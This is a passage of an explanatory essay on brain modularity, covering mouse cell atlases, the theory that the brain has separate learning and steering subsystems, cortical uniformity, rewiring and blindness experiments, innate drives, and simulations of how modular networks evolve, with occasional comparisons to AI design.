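Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues (2023), in *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain*, collected 4,388,420 cell nuclei, instead of whole cells, from 92 places in the brains of 55 mice. They kept splitting groups of nuclei until fewer than three marker genes separated the resulting groups, and ended with 4,998 clusters, 97 per cent of them neuronal.

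Both teams found the greatest variety of cells deep in the brain. Langlieb and colleagues found the most in the midbrain (the top of the brainstem), followed by the hypothalamus and then the pons and medulla, which make up the lower brainstem. In the atlas by Yao and colleagues, all the excitatory neurons of the cortex, hippocampus and smell areas together form 517 clusters. The group for the midbrain and hindbrain, which also includes the cells that release dopamine and serotonin, has 1,431. The researchers had not expected this. "We assumed that other parts of the brain would be similar to the cortex," Hongkui Zeng, who led the atlas project, said in The Scientist's article *A Cell by Cell Map of the Entire Mouse Brain*.

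Yao and colleagues profiled far more cells from the cortex than from the deep regions, so uneven sampling can't explain the result. Depth alone doesn't explain it either. The thalamus lies right beside the hypothalamus, but its excitatory neurons and those of the habenula, a small neighbour, together form only 148 clusters.

The deep regions are not more diverse by every measure. Yao and colleagues counted how many genes distinguish each pair of cell clusters within a region. The hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain have many clusters, but these resemble one another. The cortex, thalamus and cerebellum have fewer, but some are very different from each other. A single cortical area also contains more clusters than many of the individual nuclei (compact groups of neurons) in the hypothalamus or brainstem. The hypothalamus and brainstem still have more clusters in total because each nucleus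 tends to have its own, while neighbouring cortical areas share most of theirs. The cortex therefore repeats a fairly rich assortment of cells, much as a transformer repeats a layer that contains several different components.

Yao and colleagues warn that not every cluster is necessarily a true cell type, since some might be temporary states of the same cell type. They partly tested this by including about 1.1 million cells from mice in the dark phase of their day. No cluster consisted only of dark-phase cells, although 335 contained none. Large neurons often died during preparation, particularly in the midbrain and hindbrain, so those regions may have more variety than the atlas shows.

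### Scaling by copying and scaling by adding types

Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, propose an explanation for this pattern. Both helped to make the atlas by Langlieb and colleagues, and they took the central idea from Byrnes, so their agreement with Byrnes isn't independent support. They assign the cortex, hippocampus, striatum and cerebellum to a learning subsystem, and the hypothalamus, brainstem and pallidum (the part of the basal ganglia that receives the striatum's output) to a steering subsystem. In their view the learning subsystem grows by copying existing units and the steering subsystem grows by adding new kinds of cell. They express this as a power law. If a region has $N$ neurons of $T$ types, then

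$$T = cN^{b}$$

where $c$ is a constant and the exponent $b$ measures how quickly types accumulate. They describe $b$ as below 1 in learning regions and above 1 in steering regions, but give no numerical values. Suppose, for illustration, that $b$ is 0.1. A region with a thousand times as many neurons as another would then have only twice as many types. With $b$ at 1.2, a region with ten times as many neurons would have about sixteen times as many types.

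The evidence for the low exponent is fairly good, because the atlases show directly that cortical areas share their cell types. The high exponent is more doubtful. If a region consists of many small nuclei, each with its own types, the number of types grows with the number of nuclei, and this alone gives an exponent of about 1. An exponent above 1 means that larger regions have fewer neurons per type on average, which is a much stronger claim and hard to assess without the fitted values. Chen and Macosko's counts also compare different regions of a mouse brain, so they don't show what happens when evolution enlarges one region.

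The atlas makers disagree on that historical question. Yao and colleagues suggest that the deep regions, which keep the animal alive, have many dedicated cell types that have changed little, while the cell types of the upper regions have expanded and diversified faster. Chen and Macosko think nearly the opposite, that the number of types in learning regions has stayed about the same while evolution keeps adding types to steering regions, even to one as conserved as the midbrain. Both accounts fit the mouse data. Comparing atlases of several species, made by the same method, could show which is right.

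Chen and Macosko at least avoid MacLean's mistake. They say that both subsystems are ancient and that even fruit flies have a learning structure, the mushroom body. They also place compassion, curiosity and social bonding in the steering subsystem, not in a separate layer above the animal urges.

### From many cell types to innate drives

Chen and Macosko infer from the variety of cells that the genome specifies circuits in steering regions, and that these circuits together act as a reward function, a measure of success that guides what the rest of the brain learns. The first claim is easier to defend. The genome has too little storage to list every neuron's address, as calculated earlier, so genes can only specify connections through chemical differences between cells, with instructions such as "connect to cells that carry this marker". A circuit that has to work before any learning therefore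 needs chemically distinct cells, whereas a circuit wired by experience can use interchangeable ones.

Swallowing is one of Chen and Macosko's examples. A circuit in the medulla activates dozens of muscles in sequence and adjusts them to the animal's breathing and to what is in its mouth and stomach. An animal that had to learn this by trial and error would risk choking. Chen and Macosko compare such circuits to the rules in tax software, which programmers have to write one by one because no general principle generates them.

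Embryonic development offers another explanation for the many types. Transcription factors, proteins that switch other genes on and off, divide an embryo's brain into zones, and neurons may keep a chemical record of the zone they came from. Yao and colleagues have strong evidence of such a record in adults. Using only 534 transcription factor genes, a computer assigned cells to the right subclass (a broader category than a cluster) 94 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent for all 8,460 marker genes and 75 per cent for a random set of 534. Herb, Glover and Bhaduri (2023), in *Single-cell genomics reveals region-specific developmental trajectories underlying neuronal diversity*, trace the variety of neurons in the human hypothalamus to different paths of development in its regions. If the deep brain has more embryonic zones than the cortex, it could have more clusters without having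 more functions.

Lineage and function aren't strict alternatives, though, because evolution builds circuits for a purpose through development. Kim, Duncan and colleagues (2025) mapped the gene networks that divide the developing mouse hypothalamus and a neighbouring area into regions. When they disrupted two of the genes, *Dlx1* and *Dlx2*, inhibitory circuits developed abnormally, the thalamus became overexcitable and the animals' behaviour changed. Elkahlah, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Transcription factor codes patterning neuronal groundplans of the cerebrum*, point to a resemblance between the vertebrate hypothalamus and the cerebrum of insects and their relatives. Both regulate motivated behaviour and contain purpose-built circuits made from complex sets of cell types, a resemblance that lineage alone would not obviously predict.

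Lineage could inflate the count of cell types. Two clusters with different origins might have the same connections and effects, so the atlas would list two types that serve one function. The close resemblance among many deep clusters makes this a real possibility. To rule it out, researchers would have to activate or silence the clusters separately, and Langlieb and colleagues say that a substantial fraction of their types remain largely unstudied by modern methods. Chen and Macosko report that stimulating particular groups of cells in rodents can produce thirst, itching, nausea or a state like that of social isolation. These are good examples of types with a specific motivational role, but they are only a handful among thousands of clusters.

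An innate circuit need not supply a drive. The retina has dozens of neuron types in precise, stereotyped circuits, and it processes images. Many brainstem circuits control breathing, posture or eye movements. The atlases support the view that the genome specifies much of the hypothalamus and brainstem in detail, but we can't tell from cell counts how much of that detail defines what the animal wants and how much just keeps its body running. For AI design, that division matters more than the amount of detail, because a machine has no use for a swallowing reflex but may well need goals.

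### How uniform is the cortex?

Unlike the steering regions, which may be custom-made, the cortex might consist mostly of one repeated structure. In the 1950s the neurophysiologist Vernon Mountcastle found that neurons stacked in a vertical column of a cat's cortex respond to the same kind of touch on the same patch of skin. In 1978 he proposed that the whole neocortex works on one principle and that the column is its basic unit. Later versions of the cortical uniformity hypothesis build on this proposal. Dean and colleagues describe a large column as a bundle of smaller ones, with about 60,000 cells and 60 million connections, most of them no longer than a couple of millimetres. At that size, the human cortex would contain roughly 270,000 columns.

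The hypothesis appeals to people partly because of how the cortex looks under a microscope. *Brain Mechanisms of Vision* (Hubel and Wiesel, 1979) describes the cortex as a plate of tissue with about half a dozen layers. Cell density changes sharply from one layer to the next, but each layer looks much the same from place to place. Yet different regions of the plate have very different functions. One learning algorithm with different inputs would explain both the similar structure and the different functions.

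The sameness is only approximate, however. In the early twentieth century the neurologist Korbinian Brodmann divided the cortex into dozens of numbered areas by the density and arrangement of their cells, and some of his borders match functions well. Every voluntary movement, for example, depends on signals that leave through area 4. The modern Julich-Brain atlas, built from microscopic sections of post-mortem human brains, distinguishes well over a hundred cortical areas. It gives the position of each as a probability because the borders vary from person to person.

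RNA methods have revealed sharper differences. *Spatial transcriptomics in neuroscience* describes a comparison of two areas of mouse cortex. It found that the excitatory neurons of layer 4, where most signals from the senses arrive, make up a third of all excitatory neurons in the visual cortex but are missing from the medial prefrontal cortex, an area involved in decisions. The two areas therefore differ in the cells they contain as well as the signals they receive.

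Mountcastle (1997), in *The columnar organization of the neocortex*, says that modules may differ between large divisions of the brain in cell types, connections and manner of processing, but are basically similar within each division. Byrnes also defends uniformity only as a first approximation, with two exceptions. First, the genome can adjust the algorithm's settings from area to area, such as the proportions of each neuron type or how readily new connections form. Second, it sets a rough plan of long-range connections, so that, for instance, the area that moves the toes starts out with strong links to the area that senses their position. Chen and Macosko similarly treat regional differences as adjustments for particular kinds of input.

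This weaker version is plausible, but it risks becoming impossible to refute. If the absence of a whole class of neurons counts as a setting of zero, almost any difference could count as a setting. It would be more useful to know whether the areas share a learning rule, which can't be seen under a microscope. Dean and colleagues note that one group of researchers limited the single-algorithm claim to the areas that first receive signals from the senses. Planning and language seem to require a system that can order tasks in time and nest one inside another, which those sensory areas apparently don't need. But Dean and colleagues add that the sensory areas may have the same machinery and just use it less obviously.

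### Old, repeated and necessary

Even the column, the best-known repeated unit in the brain, may have no function as a unit. Kvalsund and Lepperød cite critics who argued in 2005 that columns as anatomical structures serve no specific purpose. Columns could be a by-product of how the cortex grows. Buxhoeveden, reviewing the smaller minicolumns, thinks that their neurons and connections may vary too much for any single rigid definition. An engineer who copied columns because they look regular might therefore be copying a structure that has no function.

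It is even harder to tell from anatomy whether a structure is necessary for its function. Byrnes suspects that a machine learning expert could program the equivalent of any one circuit in the brainstem or hypothalamus today, if someone could specify what it does. If so, the thousands of cell types exist because the list of rules is long and a genome has to build each rule out of cells. A computer can store an equally long list in ordinary memory and run it on identical processors, so it could need the rules without needing anything like the cells.

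Comparing species can sometimes show whether an ability depends on a particular brain structure. Crows and parrots solve difficult problems with a pallium that lacks the six layers of the mammalian neocortex, so those layers can't be required for solving such problems. The evidence for this is the birds' behaviour, and the comparison is possible only because evolution produced a capable brain with a different layout. We can't make the same comparison for the hypothalamus, because every living vertebrate has one.

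## Experiments on animals and people: what cortex can learn, and what is built in

Two areas of cortex can look alike under a microscope and still be unable to perform each other's functions. To test whether one area can take over another's function, experimenters have sent areas signals they would never normally receive, scanned people whose visual cortex never had input from the eyes, and followed patients who lost half of their cortex in childhood. Others have raised animals without a particular experience to see what develops anyway.

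### Ferrets that see with their auditory cortex

The ferret experiments that Cannell cited in support of a universal learner come from Mriganka Sur's laboratory at MIT. Signals from the eyes and the ears normally reach the cortex through separate parts of the thalamus. For *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000) operated on ferrets one day after birth. They destroyed the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure where many nerve fibres from the eye end, and cut the auditory thalamus off from its usual input. Fibres from the eye then grew into the auditory thalamus, which passed visual signals on to the primary auditory cortex, the first cortical area to receive signals from the ears. They did not operate on the cortex itself, so any changes there probably came from the new pattern of activity.

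In normal visual cortex, most neurons respond best to edges at one particular angle, and neurons with similar preferences sit together. On a map, these preferred angles rotate around certain points like the vanes of a pinwheel. When the ferrets had grown up, the team showed them striped patterns and found a map of this kind in the auditory cortex of all four rewired animals they imaged. Single neurons there were as sharply tuned to angle as those in normal visual cortex. The wiring inside the cortex had changed too. A tracer injected at one point labelled about 12 separate patches of connected cells, the same number as in visual cortex, while normal auditory cortex has about 4.

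However, the map was cruder than the one in normal visual cortex. It had 1.1 pinwheels per square millimetre instead of 4.5, and its patches were larger and less regularly spaced. In MIT News' *MIT researcher finds that part of brain used for hearing can learn*, Sur described a "less graceful organization" and concluded that a genetic programme limits what experience can do. That may be right, but poorer input might account for some of the difference, because the rewired cortex got most of its signals from a different class of retinal cell than visual cortex does.

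A companion experiment tested whether the animals could use these signals. The researchers rewired one hemisphere of each ferret's brain and trained the ferrets to respond one way to lights and another way to sounds. When lights appeared in the part of the visual field served only by the rewired pathway, the ferrets responded as they did to other lights. Destroying the visual thalamus on that side made little difference. Destroying the rewired auditory cortex removed most of the response to light but not the response to sound. The ferrets could also tell coarse stripes from fine ones through the rewired pathway, though less sharply than with normal vision.

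The rewiring impaired hearing. *The Impact of Ecological Niche on Adaptive Flexibility of Sensory Circuitry* (Pallas, 2017) reports that neurons in rewired auditory cortex that still responded to sound needed louder sounds and were less selective for pitch, and that the area's orderly map of frequencies had virtually disappeared. Pallas, who took part in the ferret work, suspects that the two layouts conflict, since visual space needs a two-dimensional map and sound frequency needs only one dimension. Where the brain does combine two senses successfully, both use the same map, usually of locations in space. This modestly supports the idea that some tasks are better kept apart, at least when the amount of tissue is fixed.

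The rewiring experiment tested whether the auditory cortex is fixed to one task, and it evidently isn't. But this can't show that a brain could do without specialised areas, because the rewired ferrets still had an area for vision, in an unusual place. The experiment also sent signals meant for one primary sensory area to another, and these areas are among the most similar parts of the cortex. Nobody knows what would have happened if the visual signals had gone to the prefrontal cortex, which handles planning.

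### A new function or an old capacity?

In *Against cortical reorganisation*, Makin and Krakauer (2023) reject the usual interpretation of the ferret experiments and of similar results. They argue that an area has reorganised only if it receives a new kind of input, performs a computation it couldn't perform before, and thereby supports new behaviour. They accept that the ferrets' auditory cortex had a new input and a new map. But an animal can notice a light without a map of angles, so the cortex may have applied a general ability to detect signals to whatever arrived. Sur's group had also suggested in its original paper that primary sensory areas perform similar operations whichever sense supplies the signals.

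The behavioural evidence is a little better than this suggests. Telling coarse stripes from fine ones takes more than detection, and *Adaptive Neuroplastic Responses in Early and Late Hemispherectomized Monkeys* cites an experiment in which hamsters with similar rewiring did as well as normal animals at telling visual patterns apart. Still, a general-purpose circuit could do this too. Makin and Krakauer's alternative is quite close to cortical uniformity, which predicts that the auditory cortex can process vision because both areas already run the same procedure. They object instead to the stronger idea that a young area could take on any function.

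They find better support in cats that are born deaf. These cats outperform hearing cats at locating objects far out in peripheral vision and at detecting motion. Researchers cooled small patches of auditory cortex to switch them off temporarily. Cooling an area that hearing cats use to locate sounds removed the deaf cats' advantage at locating objects, and cooling another area involved in spatial hearing removed their advantage at detecting motion. Both areas seem to have kept doing the same type of work, but with input from vision instead of hearing. Cooling the primary auditory cortex had no effect on vision. Another group of cats, deafened soon after birth, could no longer locate objects by sight when researchers cooled a visual area, so the auditory areas had not replaced the earlier stages of vision.

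The claim that primary areas hardly change is more doubtful. In *Early Hearing-Impairment Results in Crossmodal Reorganization of Ferret Core Auditory Cortex*, Meredith and Allman (2012) recorded from 132 neurons in three ferrets that had lost much of their hearing when young. Touch activated 72 per cent of them, compared with 1 per cent in hearing ferrets. But three animals is a small sample, and the recordings don't show that the ferrets used these responses for anything.

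It can also be hard to tell whether an input is new. Sharma and colleagues saw no visual activity when they imaged the auditory cortex of two normal ferrets. Recordings from single neurons are more sensitive, and *Visual influences on ferret auditory cortex* reports that 15 to 20 per cent of neurons in the primary auditory areas of normal ferrets respond to visual stimuli.

### Visual cortex in people born blind

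The visual cortex of people born blind becomes active when they read Braille, listen to speech or do arithmetic. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness*, set out two main explanations. The first is that each area keeps its task but takes its information from another sense. For example, an area that responds to moving objects in sighted people responds to moving sounds in blind people, and an area for recognising bodies responds when blind people feel models of hands. The second is that young cortex is flexible enough to take on very different functions, depending on the signals its connections bring. On this account, signals from the frontal cortex dominate when there are none from the eyes, and visual areas start to take part in language and reasoning.

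Makin and Krakauer accept much of the first explanation and reject the second. They cite an experiment in which the sounds of different kinds of object produced activity patterns in blind people's visual cortex similar to those that pictures produce in sighted people. Sighted people's visual cortex also carried some information about the sounds, so blindness may only have amplified an existing response. The signals may also travel by a route that sighted people have. In people who lost their sight later in life, sound reaches the primary visual cortex about 15 milliseconds after the auditory cortex, which suggests a direct connection. *Pathways of Cross-Modal Access to the Visual Cortex in Late Blindness* cites earlier modelling that found the same connection in sighted people.

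Xiao and colleagues reply that amplification doesn't seem enough to explain responses that grow with the complexity of a sentence's grammar or the difficulty of an equation. They accept the three criteria as a reasonable test of reorganisation in the strict sense, and don't claim that anyone has conclusively shown a new computation. They still use the word, but in a looser sense, to mean a change in when an area becomes active and which other areas it works with. The remaining disagreement is fairly narrow. It is about whether visual cortex ever processes language or does arithmetic itself, or is only active while other areas do so.

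The visual cortex of blind people might also be responding to effort. In *The visual cortex in the blind but not the auditory cortex*, Duymuş, Verma and colleagues (2024) gave blind volunteers easy and hard versions of four unrelated tasks: remembering letters, comparing raised shapes by touch, judging the length of tones, and pressing buttons at speed. In every task, the hard version raised activity across almost the entire visual cortex. Blindfolded sighted people, who did the first two tasks, showed no such increase. Duymuş and colleagues conclude that the visual cortex of blind people becomes part of the multiple-demand network, a set of frontal and parietal areas that become active in nearly any difficult task. This could explain why so many different tasks seem to activate it, though it fits less well with evidence that separate parts of it respond most to language, control and memory.

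Ten deaf volunteers did versions of the memory and touch tasks, and their auditory cortex showed no such response. If the result holds in larger groups, two sensory areas that lose their input can end up with different functions. That counts against the simplest version of a uniform cortex, in which input alone determines what an area does, although the two areas also differ in their long-range connections.

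All these scans record activity but don't show that a person depends on it. Magnetic pulses over the back of the head can briefly disrupt the cortex beneath, and in one experiment they doubled the errors that blind people made in reading Braille. Makin and Krakauer find it suspicious that these pulses disrupted reading more than pulses over the brain's touch area did, and they note that the effects of such pulses spread. They also cite children born with dense cataracts who had surgery as late as age 12. These children could see some things immediately and even experienced a perspective illusion, which would be odd if touch or language had taken over their visual cortex. However, some of them may have had a little sight before surgery.

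Comparing blind and sighted adults doesn't show which group has changed more since birth. Tian, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Visual experience shapes functional connectivity between occipital and non-visual networks*, compared 30 blind adults and 50 sighted adults with 475 infants about two weeks old. They measured which brain areas' activity rose and fell together at rest. In sighted adults, the visual areas beyond the primary one were linked more strongly to areas for hearing, touch and movement than to the prefrontal cortex. Blind adults showed the reverse, and the infants resembled them. So part of what looked like an effect of blindness is already present in early infancy, and sight normally changes it.

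This result partly supports both sides. The links to prefrontal cortex don't have to be new, as Makin and Krakauer would expect, but genes alone don't determine the sighted pattern either. Blindness also has effects of its own. In blind adults, language areas at the front of the brain pair up with particular parts of the visual cortex. Tian and colleagues did not find this matching in infants, although it is hard to align such small regions between infant and adult brains.

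### Living with one hemisphere

Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect one hemisphere of a child's brain to stop severe epilepsy. In *Intrinsic Functional Connectivity of the Brain in Adults*, Kliemann, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) compared brain scans of six adults who had this operation in childhood with scans of healthy volunteers and 1,482 other people. The remaining hemisphere had the usual networks, such as those for vision, movement and attention. Connections within each network were of normal strength, but connections between networks were stronger than usual.

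People often cite this study as evidence of near-normal cognition after the loss of a hemisphere. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) cite it this way in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, and infer that intelligent behaviour doesn't strictly need two hemispheres. The inference seems right, but the scans are weak evidence for it, because a brain can have normal-looking networks without normal cognition. *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness* describes two patients in whom surgeons had disconnected the right hemisphere from the rest of the brain. That hemisphere still showed the usual networks, although it had a reduced blood supply and could not guide behaviour.

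Tests of ability are more informative, and they suggest that "near-normal" describes only the better outcomes. According to an interview with researchers in Pitt Med's *Overheard*, patients with one hemisphere scored about 80 per cent on recognising both words and faces, whichever hemisphere they had kept, even though the left usually dominates for words and the right for faces. In a series of 23 patients in *Modified Vertical Parasagittal Sub-Insular Hemispherotomy*, two had completed university and held driving licences, but six had significant cognitive impairment. Several of those six had been severely impaired before surgery, so surgery may not have caused their impairment.

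These patients also keep every kind of brain part. They have one visual cortex, one motor cortex and one hippocampus instead of two of each, and the brainstem and hypothalamus remain. The operation is closer to halving the width of a network than to removing one of its components. The remaining hemisphere doesn't have to learn its new work from nothing, either. Makin and Krakauer point out that both hemispheres normally take part in language, and that in a person born without a left temporal lobe, language activity appeared in the matching areas on the right. Damage to the right hemisphere around birth can also impair language. The two hemispheres can substitute for each other so well because they were very similar to begin with.

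### What animals can do before they have seen anything

Rewiring and injury show how much development can change. Researchers study what develops without learning by controlling what an animal experiences from birth. Chicks suit this method because they can see and walk soon after hatching. Giorgio Vallortigara, Lucia Regolin and colleagues hatched chicks in darkness and found that they preferred to approach face-like arrangements of shapes over scrambled ones. The chicks also preferred dots that moved like the joints of a walking animal to dots that moved in other ways, and dots moving like a walking cat attracted them as much as dots moving like a walking hen. Chicks thus hatch with rough preferences that guide what they follow, and they learn afterwards what their own mother looks like.

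Chicks can't have learned these preferences from looking at things, but genes need not specify every connection. Pallas describes waves of spontaneous activity that cross the retina before an animal's eyes open and help wire its visual system. In this sense, an animal's brain can begin to train on signals it generates itself.

A monkey's visual cortex normally contains several patches that respond mainly to faces, in much the same places in every animal. In 2017 Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues reported on monkeys raised by staff who wore welding masks, so that the animals never saw a face. These monkeys didn't develop face patches, though they did develop a normal map of the visual field and patches for other things, including hands. They also looked at hands more than faces, while ordinary young monkeys look mostly at faces.

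Arcaro and colleagues propose that a rough map of the visual field is present at birth and that an animal's looking habits then determine which patches form on it. Monkeys tend to look straight at faces, so faces fall on the same part of the map and face patches would form in similar places. One objection to Cannell's universal learner is that brain areas do the same jobs in nearly everyone. The proposal would answer this objection without a separate genetic plan for a face area. It wouldn't explain why most monkeys look at faces, and researchers still dispute whether that preference is innate. In 2008 Yoichi Sugita found that monkeys raised without seeing faces preferred pictures of faces to pictures of other objects.

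### Chicks and vision transformers on the same diet

Justin Wood's group at Indiana University has directly compared chicks with artificial networks. The group raises chicks in chambers where the only objects are images on screens. A chick that has seen one object turn through a limited range of angles can later recognise it from new angles. In 2023 Lalit Pandey, Samantha Wood and Justin Wood built a virtual copy of the chamber, moved a simulated chick around it, and trained vision transformers on the resulting images. A vision transformer cuts an image into small patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. The networks learned without labels, by treating views close together in time as views of the same thing.

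The transformers could also recognise the object from new angles. This weakens a common argument that some visual machinery must be innate because uniform networks need far more varied data than a newborn animal gets. At least for this task, a learner with few assumptions about images can learn from one object in a nearly empty room. The comparison covers only the learning of visual features, though. The researchers chose the training signal, moved the virtual animal and fitted a classifier to read out the network's answer, whereas a real chick wants to approach the object without anyone arranging it.

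A later experiment by Wood, Elizabeth Spelke and colleagues, reported in 2024, found a limit to what chicks learn from their surroundings. The researchers raised chicks in a virtual world where objects that moved out of sight jumped to a different place. The chicks saw thousands of these events and none in which an object behaved normally. When tested, they still searched as though a hidden object stayed where it had gone. A network that learned only from the statistics of that world should have learned to predict the jumps. The chicks apparently hatched with an expectation that experience could not easily overturn. An engineer could build such an expectation into the whole network as an inductive bias, without a separate part for objects.

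### Drives and reflexes beneath the cortex

The colliculus that Sur's team destroyed in the ferrets is itself a visual system. An article in Asterisk describes it as mostly innate and able to detect motion, faces and threats before the cortex has finished processing a scene. A monkey called Helen showed how much it can do without the primary visual cortex. Lawrence Weiskrantz had removed hers, and a year later she seemed completely blind. Nicholas Humphrey, then Weiskrantz's student, recalls in *Phenomenal consciousness* that within hours of patient play he had her reaching for pieces of apple. Seven years later she could run around a room full of obstacles and pick up peanuts from the floor.

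Helen's case shows that the older route can guide complicated behaviour without primary visual cortex, but she had years of practice, so it doesn't show that this ability is innate. Laboratory mice provide better evidence of innate ability. In 2013 Melis Yilmaz and Markus Meister found that mice that had never met a bird of prey fled or froze the first time a dark disc expanded above them. Later experiments traced the escape response to the colliculus.

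Researchers can produce a specific drive by activating a specific group of cells in the hypothalamus. In 2011 Yexica Aponte, Deniz Atasoy and Scott Sternson used light to activate one such group in well-fed mice, which began to eat within minutes, without training. Asterisk reports that David Anderson's laboratory at Caltech has identified a hypothalamic circuit that combines a mouse's internal state with social contact to control mating. Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard has studied the need for company. Mice that have been alone seek out others and interact with them more than usual, much as a hungry animal eats more. The laboratory found one group of hypothalamic neurons active during isolation and another active on reunion. Without touch, the need was not satisfied, which suggests that the circuit relies on a fairly simple signal and doesn't have to recognise a companion as such.

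Stimulating certain cells is enough to produce a drive in an adult animal. This doesn't prove that the circuit formed without experience, although that is likely when the behaviour appears at once and without training. In 1994 Jaak Panksepp and colleagues reported that rats whose cortex was removed soon after birth still played together, so the urge to play can't depend on anything the cortex has learned. No one has tried giving a piece of cortex the inputs of the hypothalamus to see whether it would learn to make an animal hungry.

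## Small simulated networks: the conditions under which modules appear

In a small simulated network, researchers can apply one pressure at a time and see whether modules form. For example, they can remove the pressure to limit wiring by changing a few lines of code, whereas no experimenter can remove it from a brain and let the brain evolve again. Researchers also choose the task, so they know how it divides into parts and can check whether the network divides in the same way.

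Most of these studies measure structural modularity with $Q$, the score that Béna and Goodman used for their two-module network. $Q$ is the share of a network's connections that lie inside modules, minus the share that random rewiring would put there if each neuron kept its number of connections. The formula given earlier follows in a few steps. Let each of two modules have $N$ neurons, and let every neuron connect to all the neurons in its own module. That makes $2N^2$ internal connections. There is room for another $2N^2$ between the modules, and a fraction $p$ of these exist, so the network has $2N^2(1+p)$ connections in all and the share inside modules is $1/(1+p)$. The modules are equal in size, so random rewiring would put half of the connections inside them. Hence

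$$Q = \frac{1}{1+p} - \frac{1}{2} = \frac{1-p}{2(1+p)}$$

The maximum of ½ applies only to two modules. With $g$ equal modules it is $1 - 1/g$, so a $Q$ of 0.4 is close to the limit for two modules but only half the limit for five. Scores from networks with different numbers of modules are therefore hard to compare. When nobody knows the modules in advance, a program looks for the division of the network that gives the highest $Q$.

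### Changing goals and costly connections

In 2005 Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon proposed that modules evolve when an environment keeps changing but its problems share the same subproblems. One of their tasks used a simulated retina of eight pixels, four on the left and four on the right, and certain patterns on each side counted as objects. The network had to report whether both sides contained an object under one goal, and whether at least one side did under another. Both goals required the network to recognise left objects and right objects, and they differed only in how it combined the answers.

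Simulated evolution copies the best-scoring networks, with random changes, over many generations. When Kashtan and Alon kept switching between goals of this kind, a module evolved for each sub-goal, and after a switch only the connections between modules had to change. With a fixed goal, the networks were usually not modular. *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks* (Parter, Kashtan and Alon, 2007) adds that a network that starts out modular soon loses its modules under a fixed goal, because evolution adds connections that improve the score.

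Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009), in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, reproduced the effect in a model simple enough to solve exactly, so it isn't limited to one simulation. But it doesn't appear in every model. In the simulated gene networks of *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* (2015), hosts and parasites faced alternating targets, and modularity did not increase under any combination of settings. In nature, Parter and colleagues found more modular metabolic networks in bacteria from more changeable habitats, but *Does Habitat Variability Really Promote Metabolic Network Modularity?* (2013) questions the link.

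Changing goals may not be necessary either. Espinosa-Soto and Wagner (2010), in *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity*, found that modules can evolve when one set of genes must produce new patterns of activity while keeping the old ones, as when an embryo grows different tissues.

Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, point out that nobody knows how many natural environments change in the way Kashtan and Alon describe, or whether they change often enough. They tested the effect of connection costs, which real brains certainly face. They used the same retina with the fixed goal of detecting whether there was an object on both sides, and ran each condition 50 times with 1,000 networks for 25,000 generations. In one condition, only the percentage of correct answers over all 256 possible patterns affected a network's chance of being copied.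 In the other, shorter wiring also raised that chance, although wiring length counted in only a quarter of the comparisons.

| Median result, unless stated otherwise | Score only | Score and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| $Q$ after 25,000 generations | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Patterns answered correctly | 98% | 100% |
| Generations to adapt from "both sides" to "either side" | 65 | 3 |
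| Generations to adapt from "either side" to "both sides" | 222.5 | 12 |

Clune and colleagues searched for good networks at many combinations of wiring and modularity and found perfect ones throughout the range, so selection for the score alone does not favour modules. But the perfect networks with the least wiring were modular. They also had fewer connections for evolution to adjust, which may explain why the extra constraint on wiring improved the score. Making mutations remove connections ten times as often as they added them did not have the same effect as the constraint, so the effect seems to depend on selection for less wiring.

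The adaptation figures are less general than they look. The new goal had the same parts as the old one, so the experiment measured how fast a network can recombine functions it already performs. The connection cost also still applied after the switch, and may itself account for some of the speed. Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015), in *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy*, found that connection costs also lead to hierarchy, and that hierarchy speeds up adaptation even after controlling for modularity.

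Connection costs have produced modules less reliably in networks that learn by gradient descent, as AI models do. Béna and Goodman note that researchers in two recent studies of such networks had to combine the cost with another technique before modules appeared. Qian, Liang and Fiete obtained modules with a different penalty, based on the noise in neural signals (*Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, 2025). They report that this penalty made the networks more robust and better at handling new combinations of familiar parts.

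### Modules that no task calls for

Clune and colleagues also tried a task that can't be split into separate parts. The network had to detect whether any four pixels were on, which requires information from the whole retina. Networks that evolved with a penalty for connections were less modular on this task than on the original one, but still more modular than networks that evolved without the penalty. So a penalty for connections can produce modules even when the task has no separate parts.

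Other modules form without any task. Grid cells are neurons in the entorhinal cortex, beside the hippocampus, that become active at regularly spaced places as an animal moves. The spacing increases in jumps from one end of the region to the other. *Microcircuits for spatial coding in the medial entorhinal cortex* reports at least four modules, each with its own spacing. *Selforganization of modular activity of grid cells* (Urdapilleta, Si and Treves, 2017) showed in a model that neurons whose spacing would vary smoothly if each worked alone can form such modules when they interact.

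Khona, Chandra and Fiete (2025), in *Global modules robustly emerge from local interactions and smooth gradients*, propose a more general explanation called peak selection. MIT's *How nature organizes itself, from brain cells to ecosystems* describes its ingredients as a smooth gradient and competition between neighbours. The interactions between neurons favour a few spacings, and the gradient determines which of these has the advantage at each point in the tissue. One spacing keeps the advantage over a long stretch and then loses it to the next, so a smooth gradient produces sharp borders. Chandra reports that the model fits the measured ratios between neighbouring spacings better than earlier models. According to Sci-Art Lab, the number of modules also stays the same when the system grows, so mice and humans could use the same rules.

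A genome that specifies a gradient and a rule for local competition therefore doesn't have to describe each module, which helps with the storage problem discussed earlier. But grid-cell modules all do much the same work at different scales. Peak selection explains how a uniform sheet can divide into repeated parts, but not, by itself, how parts as different as the cortex and the hypothalamus arose.

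### Whether modules in the wiring divide the work

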